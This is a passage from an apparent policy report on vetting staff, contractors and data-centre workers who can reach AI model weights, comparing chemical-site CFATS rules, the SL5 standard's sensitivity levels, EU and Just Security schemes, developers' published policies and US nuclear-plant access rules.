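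The 2014 estimate can be rebuilt in six steps. Repeating those steps with the Council's shares shows what a narrower boundary would have changed.

1. Take the staff at tier 1 and 2 sites. There were 17,054 at sites where the danger was a release and 254,531 at theft sites, or 271,585 altogether.
2. Multiply by the share with access. A facility-wide boundary keeps all 271,585. The Council's shares give 0.80 × 17,054 + 0.15 × 254,531 = 51,823.
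3. Add 59,618 visitors, half of them frequent and half infrequent.
4. Work out how many replacements need checking each year: 20 per cent of staff and infrequent visitors, and 81.75 per cent of frequent visitors.
5. Add steps 2, 3 and 4 to get the first-year total. Only replacements need checking in the second and third years, so the yearly average N is the first-year total plus two more years of replacements, divided by three.
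6. Allow half an hour for each new person, 0.17 hours to correct the records of 5 per cent of them, and 0.17 hours to remove each person who leaves. With R replacements a year, the hours are 0.5N + 0.17 × 0.05N + 0.17R. DHS valued each hour at $42.

| | Facility-wide (100%) | Council's shares (80% or 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 271,585 | 51,823 |
| Visitors | 59,618 | 59,618 |
| Replacements a year | 84,648 | 40,696 |
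| First-year total | 415,851 | 152,137 |
| Average a year | 195,049 | 77,843 |
| Hours a year | 113,573 | 46,501 |
| Labour cost | $4.77 million | $1.95 million |

The facility-wide column matches the DHS figures, except for a rounding difference of one in the first-year total. The other column follows DHS's method, except that it applies the Council's shares to replacements as well as to the initial number of staff. DHS applied them only to the initial number, so its figures for a typical tier 2 theft site have 83 staff leaving each year out of 75 with access.

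The narrower boundary cuts the yearly average by 60 per cent. The reduction would be larger if visitors did not make up most of the people still to be checked. If every site also escorted all its visitors, the first-year total would fall to about 62,000, or 15 per cent of the facility-wide figure. A developer would likewise lose much of the benefit if it narrowed its boundary for employees but gave every supplier's technician unescorted access.

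The saving in labour cost is less impressive, at about $2.8 million a year across some 619 sites, or roughly $4,550 per site. At $42 an hour, that would pay for about two hours of escorting a week. A site that had to install new internal doors, or escort electricians to a storage cage every day, could easily spend more than it saved.

But these figures cover only the cost of sending information to DHS for the watchlist check. DHS left out the computer systems, training and security officers' time needed to manage the data, because it considered these to be normal costs of the other three checks. It also left out changes to a site's layout. The estimate is about $24 per submission. That figure would be misleading for vetting that involves interviews and an investigator. The deeper the vetting, the more a company saves by vetting fewer people, and the easier it is to justify paying for doors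 and escorts.

The official estimate later fell sharply. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program* (2022), a request to renew approval for collecting the information, estimated the burden at 149,271 responses and 24,879 hours, down from 203,305 responses and 33,884 hours in the previous approval. Both estimates average ten minutes per response, compared with the half hour that DHS had allowed for a new submission in 2014. By 2022 the programme covered all four tiers, for which DHS had once predicted an average of 888,038 people a year. The fall suggests that the early estimate was far too high, but it doesn't prove that sites drew narrow boundaries, because the number of regulated sites and the method of counting may also have changed.

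### The case for an asset-based boundary

An asset-based boundary reduces vetting the most when the asset is compact and few people need access to it. It also affects far fewer people's privacy, and a company that checks 50 people can examine each more closely than one that checks 1,000. The checks are also easier to justify to staff, because the company can tell each person which asset led to theirs.

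Drawing the boundary around assets also helps a company cut unnecessary access. The company has to find out who can reach the assets, and it will usually discover people whose access it can remove. A facility-wide rule gives managers less reason to look for them, because everyone who works on site needs vetting, whether or not they can open the storage cage.

A company that vets only some of the people on a site has to keep the others away from the asset, so it needs locked doors within the site, staff to manage permissions, and escorts for unvetted people who occasionally need to enter. Each time an employee changes role, someone must check whether the new role falls inside the boundary. Escorts who do the job every day may also stop paying attention.

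The more serious weakness is that any mistake in the list becomes a gap in the vetting. The theft sites are an example, because they can also lose chemicals through diversion. According to DHS, diversion often looks like an ordinary sale, in which someone poses as a genuine customer and buys a product to turn into a weapon. If a wholesaler vets everyone with a key to the cage but not the clerk who approves new customers, it has left out someone with indirect access, who can get the chemical released without touching it.

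### The case for a facility-wide boundary

A facility-wide boundary is much easier to enforce. The guard at the gate only has to know whether a person has a valid pass, not which systems they can use or which project they work on. The company doesn't have to decide again whether to vet an employee who changes teams. If it has forgotten to list an asset inside the perimeter, it has at least vetted the people who can physically reach it.

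A boundary around the whole site also covers information that people can see or hear. Someone who works near a research team may overhear a discussion, read a whiteboard or notice a document on a printer, none of which a permissions table would record. The engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room allegedly needed only to get through the door. For know-how that most technical staff discuss every day, the two boundaries may cover nearly the same people, as they did at the chemical plants where the Council put the share of staff with access at 80 per cent. At that level, a company that drew the boundary around assets would pay for doors and an elaborate list to exempt only a fifth of its staff.

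But a facility-wide boundary can require vetting many people for little benefit. In the estimate for tiers 1 and 2, it adds about 220,000 employees and resident contractors who, according to the Council, had no access to anything restricted. Each of them would have to hand over personal details, and some would face delays because they shared a name with someone on the watchlist. Having to vet so many people also pushes a company towards cheap, shallow checks, which may be too weak for the few people who can do the most damage.

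A pass can also create false confidence. If staff assume that everyone inside the gate is trustworthy, they may leave doors open or share passwords. The company would then have vetted more people but also given more of them a way to reach its assets.

An asset-based boundary saves (1 − p)Nv a year in vetting compared with vetting the whole site, where N is the number of people on the site, p is the share who can reach a critical asset, and v is the yearly cost of vetting one person. It is cheaper overall if that saving exceeds the yearly cost of the extra doors, escorts and list-keeping. The saving falls from 85% of the whole-site vetting bill when p is 0.15 to 20% when p is 0.8. The formula measures only money, and a company should first ask whether it can reliably work out who can reach the asset, because otherwise it has no sound basis for excusing anyone from vetting.

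### The incentive to draw the line too tightly

Sites had a financial reason to abuse the freedom that made RBPS 12 affordable. A manager who left a control room outside the restricted area saved money on checks immediately, while any harm was uncertain and might fall mostly on the neighbours. An honest manager could leave out the control room too, by thinking of the tank as the asset and forgetting the computer that opens its valves.

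The main safeguard was that DHS had to approve each site's plan, including its boundary, as meeting the standard. CISA's broad definition of a critical asset gave reviewers grounds to object, because it explicitly included the computer systems that manage chemical processes, security and business operations. That definition would cover the valve computer and probably the wholesaler's ordering system. Inspectors could later compare the plan with the site.

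This arrangement still relied heavily on the reviewer, who could see from a plan what the site had included but needed to understand the plant to notice what was missing. The consultancy ALL4 reminded sites that they also had to audit themselves every year, to confirm that everyone with access to the restricted area had gone through all the checks. Such an audit can find an unvetted person inside the restricted area, but not a boundary drawn in the wrong place. A site with a tiny restricted area would find the audit especially easy to pass.

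For an AI developer, the equivalent of plan approval would be a decision by someone who neither pays for the vetting nor runs the team it would slow down. That person needs to see which assets the company left out as well as which people it chose to vet. They should also ask an engineer to try to reach a protected asset from outside the boundary, since a successful attempt would be harder to dispute than a diagram.

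### The lapse of CFATS

Congress let the legal authority for CFATS expire on 28 July 2023. CISA announced that it could no longer enforce the rules, carry out inspections or require sites to follow their security plans. Sites also no longer had to send information through the online system that the watchlist check used. CISA encouraged sites to keep their security measures voluntarily. In September 2025, its page still described the authority as expired.

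That page explains how the checks worked but doesn't say how many people the government screened or how many matches it found. The burden estimates don't supply these figures either, because they only predict how many names sites would submit. CFATS is therefore good evidence of how a boundary changes the size of the vetted population and how a regulator can let companies propose their own boundaries, but it doesn't show whether one boundary caught more dangerous people than the other.

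The lapse also shows the risk of relying on a check that only a government can perform. When the authority expired, a chemical company could still verify identities, criminal records and the right to work, but it had no substitute for the watchlist check. A developer whose vetting includes a government check should decide in advance what it will do if that check stops.

### When the asset is a file

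Unlike a drum of chemicals, which has to leave through a gate and will eventually be missed, model weights can leave over a network while the original stays in place. Someone may be able to copy them from home, from another company's office or from another country. A boundary around the developer's buildings would miss all of these people, but would include a receptionist who has no access to the weights.

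RBPS 12 covered access to restricted areas or critical assets. A process engineer who could operate a plant's control system from home had access to a critical asset, even if he never entered the restricted area. An AI developer can likewise require vetting for anyone who may enter a restricted area unescorted or who can reach a listed asset from anywhere.

The developer can also treat part of its network as a site and vet everyone who can log in to the machines that hold the weights, whatever they do there. This keeps the rule simple without vetting everybody in the building. But the developer also has to vet people with indirect access who can get around the login, such as people in other offices who can rewrite the software it depends on.

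Escorting also works differently when the asset is a file. A vetted employee can watch a visitor's screen and end the session if something looks wrong, much as an escort would on a factory floor. Recording the session for later review resembles the video monitoring that DHS was willing to consider, but it protects a file less well than a drum. A guard who sees a theft on camera may still stop the lorry at the gate, whereas a copied file may be beyond recovery by the time anyone watches the recording. If a developer wants to monitor visitors instead of vetting them, the monitoring has to be live, or the system has to prevent copying.

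The difference between the Council's two shares suggests where each boundary suits an AI developer. Weights are like the product in the locked cage, so a boundary around them can save a lot of vetting. Research know-how is more like the pipework of an open plant, because it is found in most of the places where people work. To protect it, a developer may do better with a modest check on everyone who enters its research offices or joins its internal chat. It can then keep the expensive investigations for those who can reach the weights.

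## Setting vetting tiers for staff who can reach model weights

Staff who need vetting can do very different amounts of harm. One engineer may be able to copy a model's weights, while a colleague can only send the model questions. A developer that gives everyone the same check must either investigate both thoroughly, which wastes effort on the colleague, or check both lightly, which is too little for the engineer. Most schemes therefore use tiers instead of a single list.

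Tiered vetting can save a lot of time. If a full investigation takes 30 hours and a basic check takes one, a company with 1,000 employees needs 30,000 hours to investigate them all. If it investigates only the 50 who could copy the weights and gives the other 950 the basic check, it needs 2,450 hours. But the company then has to set several cutoffs instead of one, and a manager who wants a new hire to start quickly has a reason to argue for the lower tier.

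### How the US government grades positions

US government agencies grade a position before they look at the person who will fill it. They use a method called the Position Designation System. In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a description of it by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which comes down to four steps:

1. The agency sets out the position's duties and responsibilities.
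2. It estimates how much damage the holder's misconduct could do to the agency's work. This gives the position a risk level.
3. It estimates whether the holder could also damage national security, and how badly. This gives the position a sensitivity level.
4. It uses the results to decide how deep the background investigation must go.

A rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires agencies to use this system for national-security positions. These positions have three sensitivity grades, based on the damage the holder could do: noncritical-sensitive for significant or serious damage, critical-sensitive for exceptionally grave damage, and special-sensitive for damage beyond estimate. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also tells agencies to use the system. The tier of investigation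 then determines what data investigators collect, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

Because the grade belongs to the job, a manager cannot lower it for a candidate they like, and two people in the same job face the same check. The government also vets applicants for public-trust positions. According to RAND's guide for federal applicants, an agency must decide whether these applicants are eligible even if the work involves nothing classified. AI developers have similar jobs. For example, an engineer may be able to switch off a model's safeguards but not read its weights.

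A developer can't copy the method exactly, because job titles are a poor guide to access at a technology company. It should grade each position by the access it found in its trace and by the worst thing the holder could do with that access.

### The five levels of the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues adapted this practice for AI developers in draft 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at AI developers does not reach this level, so the standard describes something to build towards.

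Under the standard, a developer gives every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to covered models and to security-critical infrastructure. A covered model is one that the company has decided needs SL5 protection because of what it can do. Because access to infrastructure counts, administrators can receive a high level even if they have no permission to open the weights.

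| Level | Access | Checks | What the person must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Left to a separate document | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Also two-person approval, and giving notice of travel |
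| SenL-5 | Custody of weights | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 it means periodic criminal-record checks and audits of the person's accounts. At SenL-5 the company closely monitors what the person does on the most restricted systems. Rescreening is also somewhat more frequent at higher levels.

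The standard calls its disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire that applicants for a federal clearance fill in. The private version would rely on sources that a company can lawfully consult. Staff at all five levels would complete it, so even a receptionist would give a comprehensive account of their background. The standard elsewhere describes the SenL-1 checks as "baseline", which suggests that the company would do less to verify a receptionist's answers than a custodian's. It would still collect a great deal of private information about people who can do little harm. A developer aiming at a lower security level could reasonably require the long form only for SenL-3 and above.

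The obligations in the last column mostly apply after hiring. An engineer at SenL-3 would probably have had to report approaches like those a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly made to Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A reporting rule helps honest employees who are under pressure. Someone who intends to betray the company may not report anything, but the rule gives the company grounds to act if it later discovers a concealed contact.

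The table has gaps because Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definitions, the criteria for judging a file and the treatment of borderline jobs to a separate SenL Framework Document. The task force appears to have published it. The standard's reference list dates the framework to November 2025 and links to the task force's website. In January 2026, a Hacker News user called luiscosio, apparently the standard's co-author Luis Cosio, wrote that the project had published it. He described it as a way to label by sensitivity a company's assets, including weights, training data and test sets, and set rules for each label on who may have access and what the company must log.

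The standard alone is enough to recognise a job at the very top or bottom of the scale, but it doesn't define the line between SenL-2 and SenL-3. That line matters because many researchers may fall near it and the duty to report foreign contacts starts there.

### Weight enclaves and Red Zones

The standard protects weights with three nested layers. The outermost is the Red Zone, a hardened area with unbroken walls, no wireless devices and entrances with two interlocking doors. Inside it, staff develop and run covered models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. The innermost layer is made up of weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights.

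Inside an enclave, the company can train, run, adjust and study a covered model. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. The paper gives no figure for this limit, but at 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to copy out. The method works only if the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out of the enclave, as the paper acknowledges.

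These measures reduce the harm that most researchers could do. Someone working elsewhere on the SL5 Network can give a covered model tasks and read its answers, but can't quickly copy the weights. If vetting levels depended on access alone, the developer could place that person well below the custodians and skip a deep investigation.

The rule for Red Zones removes much of this saving. Only someone with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a Red Zone, even in an ordinary San Francisco office building. A SenL-4 researcher who uses the SL5 Network every day would therefore need an escort every day.

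The standard combines an asset-based definition with a facility-wide one, as the US rules for chemical sites did. A position's level depends on its access to listed assets, while the door rule applies to everyone in the restricted part of the building, whatever they work on. This guards against mistakes in the asset list, because someone the company has graded too low still cannot enter alone. It also makes the standard far more demanding than its five levels make it appear, since staff at four of them cannot work in the restricted area alone.

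The rule would be less burdensome if few people worked in the zone. Thiergart and colleagues say that a primary use for SL5 is to protect a developer approaching fully automated AI research, where models run most of the experiments. Such a company might need only a few people on the protected network. The rule would be much harder to follow for a company whose research still depends on hundreds of people.

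### Why the escorts run out

The standard gives no staffing figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A developer has 300 people working in a Red Zone, of whom 60 hold SenL-5. The other 240 need escorts. If one escort can watch four people, the developer needs 240 ÷ 4 = 60 escorts, which would take every SenL-5 holder it has. The custodians of its weights would then have no time for their own work.

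The same sum works for other companies. Let N be the number of people in the zone, S the number with SenL-5, k the number of people one escort can watch, and a the share of their time that SenL-5 holders spend escorting. There are enough escorts if k × a × S is at least N − S, which means that S must be at least N ÷ (1 + ka). With 300 people and four to an escort, the results are:

| Share of SenL-5 holders' time spent escorting | SenL-5 holders needed |
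|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 25% | 150 |
| 10% | 215 |
| None | 300 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out night shifts, holidays and illness. They also hold only if the 240 people can always be divided into groups of four, with each group in one room. Watching four programmers is much harder than watching four electricians, because the escort would have to understand what is happening on four screens at once. If each escort could watch only two people, the developer would need at least 100 SenL-5 holders, all escorting full-time.

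The obvious remedy is to vet more people at the top level. Raising the number from 60 to 150 would let SenL-5 holders spend three-quarters of their time on their own work. It would also require interviewing and investigating 90 more people, some of whom might refuse or fail. The larger group need not have access to the weights, as long as the company treats passing the SenL-5 check and holding custody as separate decisions.

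The developer could also shrink the zone or move work out of it. Suppose 180 of the 300 people can do their jobs on public models or ordinary product code, and none of them holds SenL-5. If they move to another floor, 120 people remain, and the 60 without SenL-5 need 15 escorts at a time. Each SenL-5 holder then spends a quarter of their time escorting, the same as in the plan to vet 90 more people, but no additional investigations are needed.

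Moving people out works only if their new desks have no network path to protected information. An engineer who needs a covered model's answers all day can't move, even if their own project is harmless. The company should therefore find out which jobs need the SL5 Network before it builds the hardened perimeter, because moving the perimeter afterwards is expensive.

### What a private employer cannot find out

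Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest approximation of a government clearance that is feasible in the private sector. They say it is an open question whether that is enough for SL5, and that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

A private investigator can confirm a candidate's degree and ask a former colleague whether the candidate seemed honest, but can't search intelligence files to see whether that colleague works for a foreign service. More interviews don't solve this problem, because a well-prepared spy will have a plausible history and friendly referees. Private vetting is weakest at the top tier, where the developer expects the most capable attackers and relies most on the result.

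Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum in early June directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance. The article suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. The company would learn more than it could alone, but it would have to act without seeing the reasons. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its five areas of work.

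The SL5 Task Force may also be revising its approach. The task force's *Personnel Screening*, an unofficial online copy of a later draft, describes two paths. In the first, the government investigates and judges staff under a formal partnership with the company. The second uses the SenL levels and is for companies without such a partnership. The copy describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. A developer shouldn't build its programme around this text until the task force confirms it.

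Even with a government partner, a developer would have to decide which people to submit for vetting. It would probably need a short list, because the government has limited capacity and its clearance process is already slow. The developer would use the tiers to decide whom to submit first.

### Two simpler definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a single threshold for vetting. Its measures against insider threats include background checks for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters (weights). A model that the public can use only through a website still has unreleased parameters, so the measure covers such models as well as those in development.

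This definition is asset-based, and it extends beyond the permissions list to people with indirect access because it includes anyone who "might reasonably obtain" access. That phrase is open to interpretation. One company may count only people who could get access today, while another counts anyone who might join the relevant team next month.

The measure is also less specific than the SL5 standard about how thorough each check should be, so developers have to decide that themselves. A company could search criminal records for everyone the measure covers and plausibly claim to have checked them, even though such a search would reveal nothing about a custodian's debts or foreign employers.

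The scale that Just Security published has three steps, which follow what an employee can do:

- Most employees need only a check of their immigration or citizenship status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, need a review of their "substantive contacts". These include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.
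- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need the closest scrutiny. The article suggests a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from those that the government uses for clearances, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

This scale was designed to let companies keep foreign employees while complying with export rules, so it would miss a US citizen bribed by a rival company. To use it against insider threats generally, a developer would have to apply each step to everyone with the relevant access and look for domestic as well as foreign conflicts of interest.

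Applying the schemes to five jobs shows where they differ:

| Person | SL5 standard | EU Code | Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with no route to the weights | SenL-1 | No check | Status and lists only |
| Tester who can query an unreleased model but not reach its weights | Depends on the separate framework | No check | Review of contacts |
| Engineer who can disable safeguards but not reach the weights | Probably a high level, if safeguards count as security-critical infrastructure | No check | Closest scrutiny |
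| Administrator who can reset a custodian's login | Probably a high level | Background check | Closest scrutiny, if the company counts indirect access |
| Custodian who can copy the weights | SenL-5 | Background check | Closest scrutiny |

The EU measure is the narrowest because it concerns theft of the weights. Just Security's scale also covers people who could misuse a model or weaken its safeguards. It includes people who only use a model partly because the model can produce export-controlled information on request, so using it can matter as much as possessing it.

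For a developer not yet trying to reach SL5, three steps are probably enough. It can use the EU wording to find everyone who might reach the weights, add the people who could misuse a powerful model or weaken its safeguards, and reserve the deepest checks for those who could cause a disaster alone. Five levels give finer control, but the developer would have to define the middle levels clearly and assign people to keep thousands of grades up to date.

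### What developers publish about vetting their own staff

Several developers have published policies on how they will protect models with dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes from 12 of these policies. The policies contain a fair amount of detail on which attackers the companies want to stop, but much less on which employees they vet.

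The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR compared, which Anthropic has since replaced, set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. The standard was meant to stop attackers including "internal employees", but it covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, non-targeted techniques. It therefore probably didn't cover an employee whom a foreign service had specifically recruited to steal weights, which is the kind of insider the SL5 standard is meant to resist. Outsiders also can't tell from the list of attackers whether the measures would stop someone who already works on the machines that hold the weights.

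OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several kinds of protection for models that reach its "High" threshold, including access management and operational security. These categories could cover vetting, but the passages METR quotes do not specify which staff OpenAI vets or which insiders it aims to stop.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels in line with RAND's. For models that reach its first threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, it recommends level 2, which doesn't cover insiders. It recommends level 3, the first to cover insiders, for models that greatly accelerate AI research. For models that could automate such research, it recommends level 4, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Google DeepMind may well defend against insiders at every level, but its published targets don't commit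 it to doing so for models that reach only the weapons, cyber or manipulation threshold.

Two other companies set different targets. Microsoft says its security for high-risk models should protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. xAI says its measures are sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That claim does not cover an employee working for a government.

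In the passages on securing model weights quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison, no company says which jobs require a background check, how deep the check goes or who decides. The companies may vet staff thoroughly without publishing their rules, or may have published them elsewhere or since the comparison.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of the people with access to weights would help a spy decide whom to approach. But that isn't a reason to hide the rule for who must be vetted. A company could say that it investigates everyone who can copy weights or grant access to them, and report how many of those people have passed, without naming anyone. Outsiders could then compare its coverage with that of other developers.

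### Cutting access instead of vetting more people

A developer can also raise its coverage by removing people's access. If 60 people can reach the weights and 20 have passed vetting, coverage is 33 per cent. Vetting the other 40 would raise it to 100 per cent, and so would closing the routes they use. Closing a route also protects against people who pass vetting and later turn against the company.

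RAND's experts disagreed in 2024 about how far developers could cut access. The policies that METR compared show that several companies had accepted the general idea by the end of 2025:

| Company | Who may reach the weights |
|---|---|
| Meta | A core research team for high-risk models, and a small number of experts for critical-risk ones |
| Microsoft | Core research, safety and security teams, for the most capable models |
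| NVIDIA | Essential personnel, at first, for models that show frontier capabilities before release |
| Amazon | Engineers and data scientists in designated permission groups, who log in with hardware security tokens |
| Cohere | People whose role needs it, with tighter limits for unreleased weights |

None of the quoted passages gives a number. A "core research team" could have 15 members or 500, so these policies don't show whether any of the companies has reached the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. The policies are also promises about how a company will treat certain models, and METR's comparison doesn't test whether the companies keep them.

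Cohere also mentions just-in-time access, in which a person receives permission for a particular task and loses it afterwards. This can greatly reduce the number of people who could copy the weights at a given moment, and it makes unusual requests easier to notice. It does less to reduce the number who need vetting. If 40 engineers can request access and three have it on an average afternoon, the company should vet all 40, because any of them might obtain it. The number who need vetting falls only if someone who understands the work examines each request and sometimes refuses.

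Two-person approval limits what each person can do with the access that remains. The SL5 standard requires it for critical operations involving covered models, and at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian for any operation on the weights. The other doesn't have to hold SenL-5, so a developer could draw on SenL-4 staff, who already have to acknowledge the two-person rule in their access agreements. The developer can enforce the rule with software that requires both approvals, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

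A simple calculation shows how requiring two-person approval and giving fewer people access reinforce each other. Assume each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. This percentage is made up, and nobody knows the true one.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
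|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Cutting the group with access from 60 people to 20 reduces the risk of theft by a little more than half if one person can steal the weights alone, and by about six-sevenths if two-person approval means a theft takes two willing people. The real benefit could be smaller because people are not independent of one another. A foreign service that has recruited one employee may ask that employee to recommend a friend for the next vacancy.

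Two-person approval doesn't replace vetting, either. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* covers the staff who manage, mostly by hand, the master key for the internet's address system. It warns that neglecting personnel security will jeopardise multi-person control. If a company pairs a vetted custodian with someone it has never checked, an attacker may be able to place an accomplice in the unvetted job and need to corrupt only the custodian.

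Vetting tiers should also account for the people who maintain the approval system. An administrator who can add a false approver, or switch the system off during an emergency repair, can act alone where the rules require two people. When a developer cuts its researchers' access, these administrators may then be most of the people who can still reach the weights, and some may work for another company.

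## Covering data centres, administrators and contractors

Some people who can reach a model's weights have never trained a model and have no reason to open a weight file. They replace disks, reset passwords, guard doors and repair the cooling, often for another company. A developer that starts its vetting list with its research teams will miss most of them.

The more of its computing infrastructure a developer rents, the more of the people it needs to vet are employed by other companies. Some developers run their own data centres. Under colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and usually the guards, while the developer owns the machines. A cloud provider supplies all of this and also owns and runs the machines, which the developer rents.

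### Roles that are easy to miss

Tracing access to the weights should find all the roles in this table, provided the trace covers buildings and suppliers as well as accounts. The employer in the last column normally does any checks on the worker, which may be no more than an ordinary hiring check.

| Role | What the person may be able to reach | Asset-based definition | Facility-wide definition | Usual employer |
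|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Disks, cables and control ports | Yes, if they work on machines that hold weights or keys | Yes | Developer, landlord or maintenance firm |
| Colocation staff | Power, cooling and the doors to the tenant's machines | Yes, if they can open those doors | Yes | Landlord |
| Cloud administrator | The software that runs the rented machines | Yes, unless encryption shuts them out | Only if they work on site | Cloud provider |
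| Chip-vendor engineer | The chips' built-in software and fault records | Yes, if they can change that software | Only if they enter unescorted | Chip maker |
| Identity or network administrator | Staff logins, or the routes into and out of the network | Yes | Only if they work on site | Developer or IT contractor |
| Help-desk worker | Password resets and staff laptops | Yes, if they can reset the login of someone on the list | Only if they work on site | Developer or IT contractor |
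| Guard | Keys, cameras and alarms | Yes, if they control the way into a listed room | Yes | Security company |
| Cleaner | Every room on their round, often when it is empty | Yes, if the round includes a listed room | Yes, unless escorted | Cleaning company |
| Builder | Walls, wiring and locks | Easy to miss, because the assets arrive later | Yes, once the site is restricted | Building firm or subcontractor |
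| Visitor | Whatever they can see or touch | No, if escorted | No, if escorted | Anyone |

Neither a facility-wide definition nor an asset-based one is enough by itself for a data centre. A facility-wide definition misses people who work remotely, and an asset-based one depends on details such as which rooms a cleaner's key opens.

Technicians can do harm with very little permission on the computer system. Someone alone with a machine can take out a disk, plug a device into a control port or restart the machine from a disk they brought. Encryption makes a stolen disk much less useful, but it doesn't necessarily stop a technician from tampering with a running machine.

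Chip-vendor engineers visit less often, but they may know the hardware better than anyone at the developer. They sometimes replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts before everything else on the machine, and monitoring tools that start later may not detect a malicious change. These engineers may also work remotely or take a faulty part away for repair, so a rule about who enters the building won't cover everything they do.

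A help-desk worker who can replace the password and login device of someone with custody of the weights can log in as that person. An outsider could do the same by phoning an honest help-desk worker and pretending to be the custodian, which vetting the worker would not prevent. It is usually better to move this power over the few most sensitive accounts from the help desk to a small group of vetted administrators.

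Laptop repairs can also give people access to model weights. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly keep them inside data centres. While any weights remain on laptops, the trace should also include the people who repair, replace and dispose of those laptops.

Before construction starts, a developer should decide which trades it will vet. An electrician who leaves before the first machine arrives never has access to the weights, but can leave a listening device in a wall or a hidden tap on a cable. The SL5 standard applies parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the things developers must plan years ahead. The people who install network cables, locks, cameras and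 alarms are the strongest candidates for vetting. Others can work under supervision if someone inspects their work before the walls are closed.

### How nuclear plants define who needs vetting

US nuclear plants also depend on many people who don't run the reactor but could still cause a disaster. The plants' vetting rule is useful to AI developers because it covers people who never go near the site as well as those who enter it.

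A nuclear plant has a protected area, which is surrounded by a physical barrier with controlled entrances. Inside it are vital areas, which contain equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, required at least two physical barriers around vital equipment in an older version of its physical-security rule. For an AI developer, the protected area might be the data-centre building, and the vital areas might be the halls with machines that hold weights, the room with the encryption keys and the room with the login servers.

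The vetting rule is section 73.56 of the federal nuclear regulations, which the eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* reproduces. It requires the plant's operator to vet four groups:

| Whom the nuclear rule covers | Closest roles at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Anyone to whom the operator intends to grant unescorted access to protected or vital areas | Technicians, landlord's staff, cleaners and contractors with data-centre passes |
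| Anyone whose duties let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm operational safety, security or emergency preparedness | Identity, network and cloud administrators, some help-desk workers, and engineers who can change the software on the machines |
| Anyone responsible for carrying out the plant's protective strategy, including armed officers, alarm operators and response team leaders | Guards, camera and alarm operators, and staff who respond to break-ins or hacking |
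| The official who decides on access, and the reviewers at contractors that run vetting programmes | The person who approves vetting results, and reviewers at suppliers |

An operator may also add others, such as particular employees of a contractor.

The clause about electronic action covers people who could act from outside the site, such as a network administrator who could switch off a safety system from home. It applies according to what someone's duties allow them to do, so their job title or office address doesn't exempt them. But an AI developer should go a little further and include anyone who has the access, whether or not their duties call for it, because an engineer who changed teams last year may still have an old account that can reach the weights.

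The operator has to vet the people who decide on others' access because one corrupt reviewer could approve an accomplice and defeat every other check. The rule also covers the people who gather and handle the evidence. An outside investigator who collects information for the reviewer must have passed checks on identity, local criminal record, credit, reputation and the past three years of employment. Vetting files would be valuable to a spy because they show which employees have debts or a criminal record.

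Passing the checks doesn't allow someone into every part of the plant. Each vital area has its own list, limited to people with a continuing need to enter it, and a manager who directs their work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. An AI developer could similarly vet all its technicians but let only some of them into the hall that holds unreleased weights.

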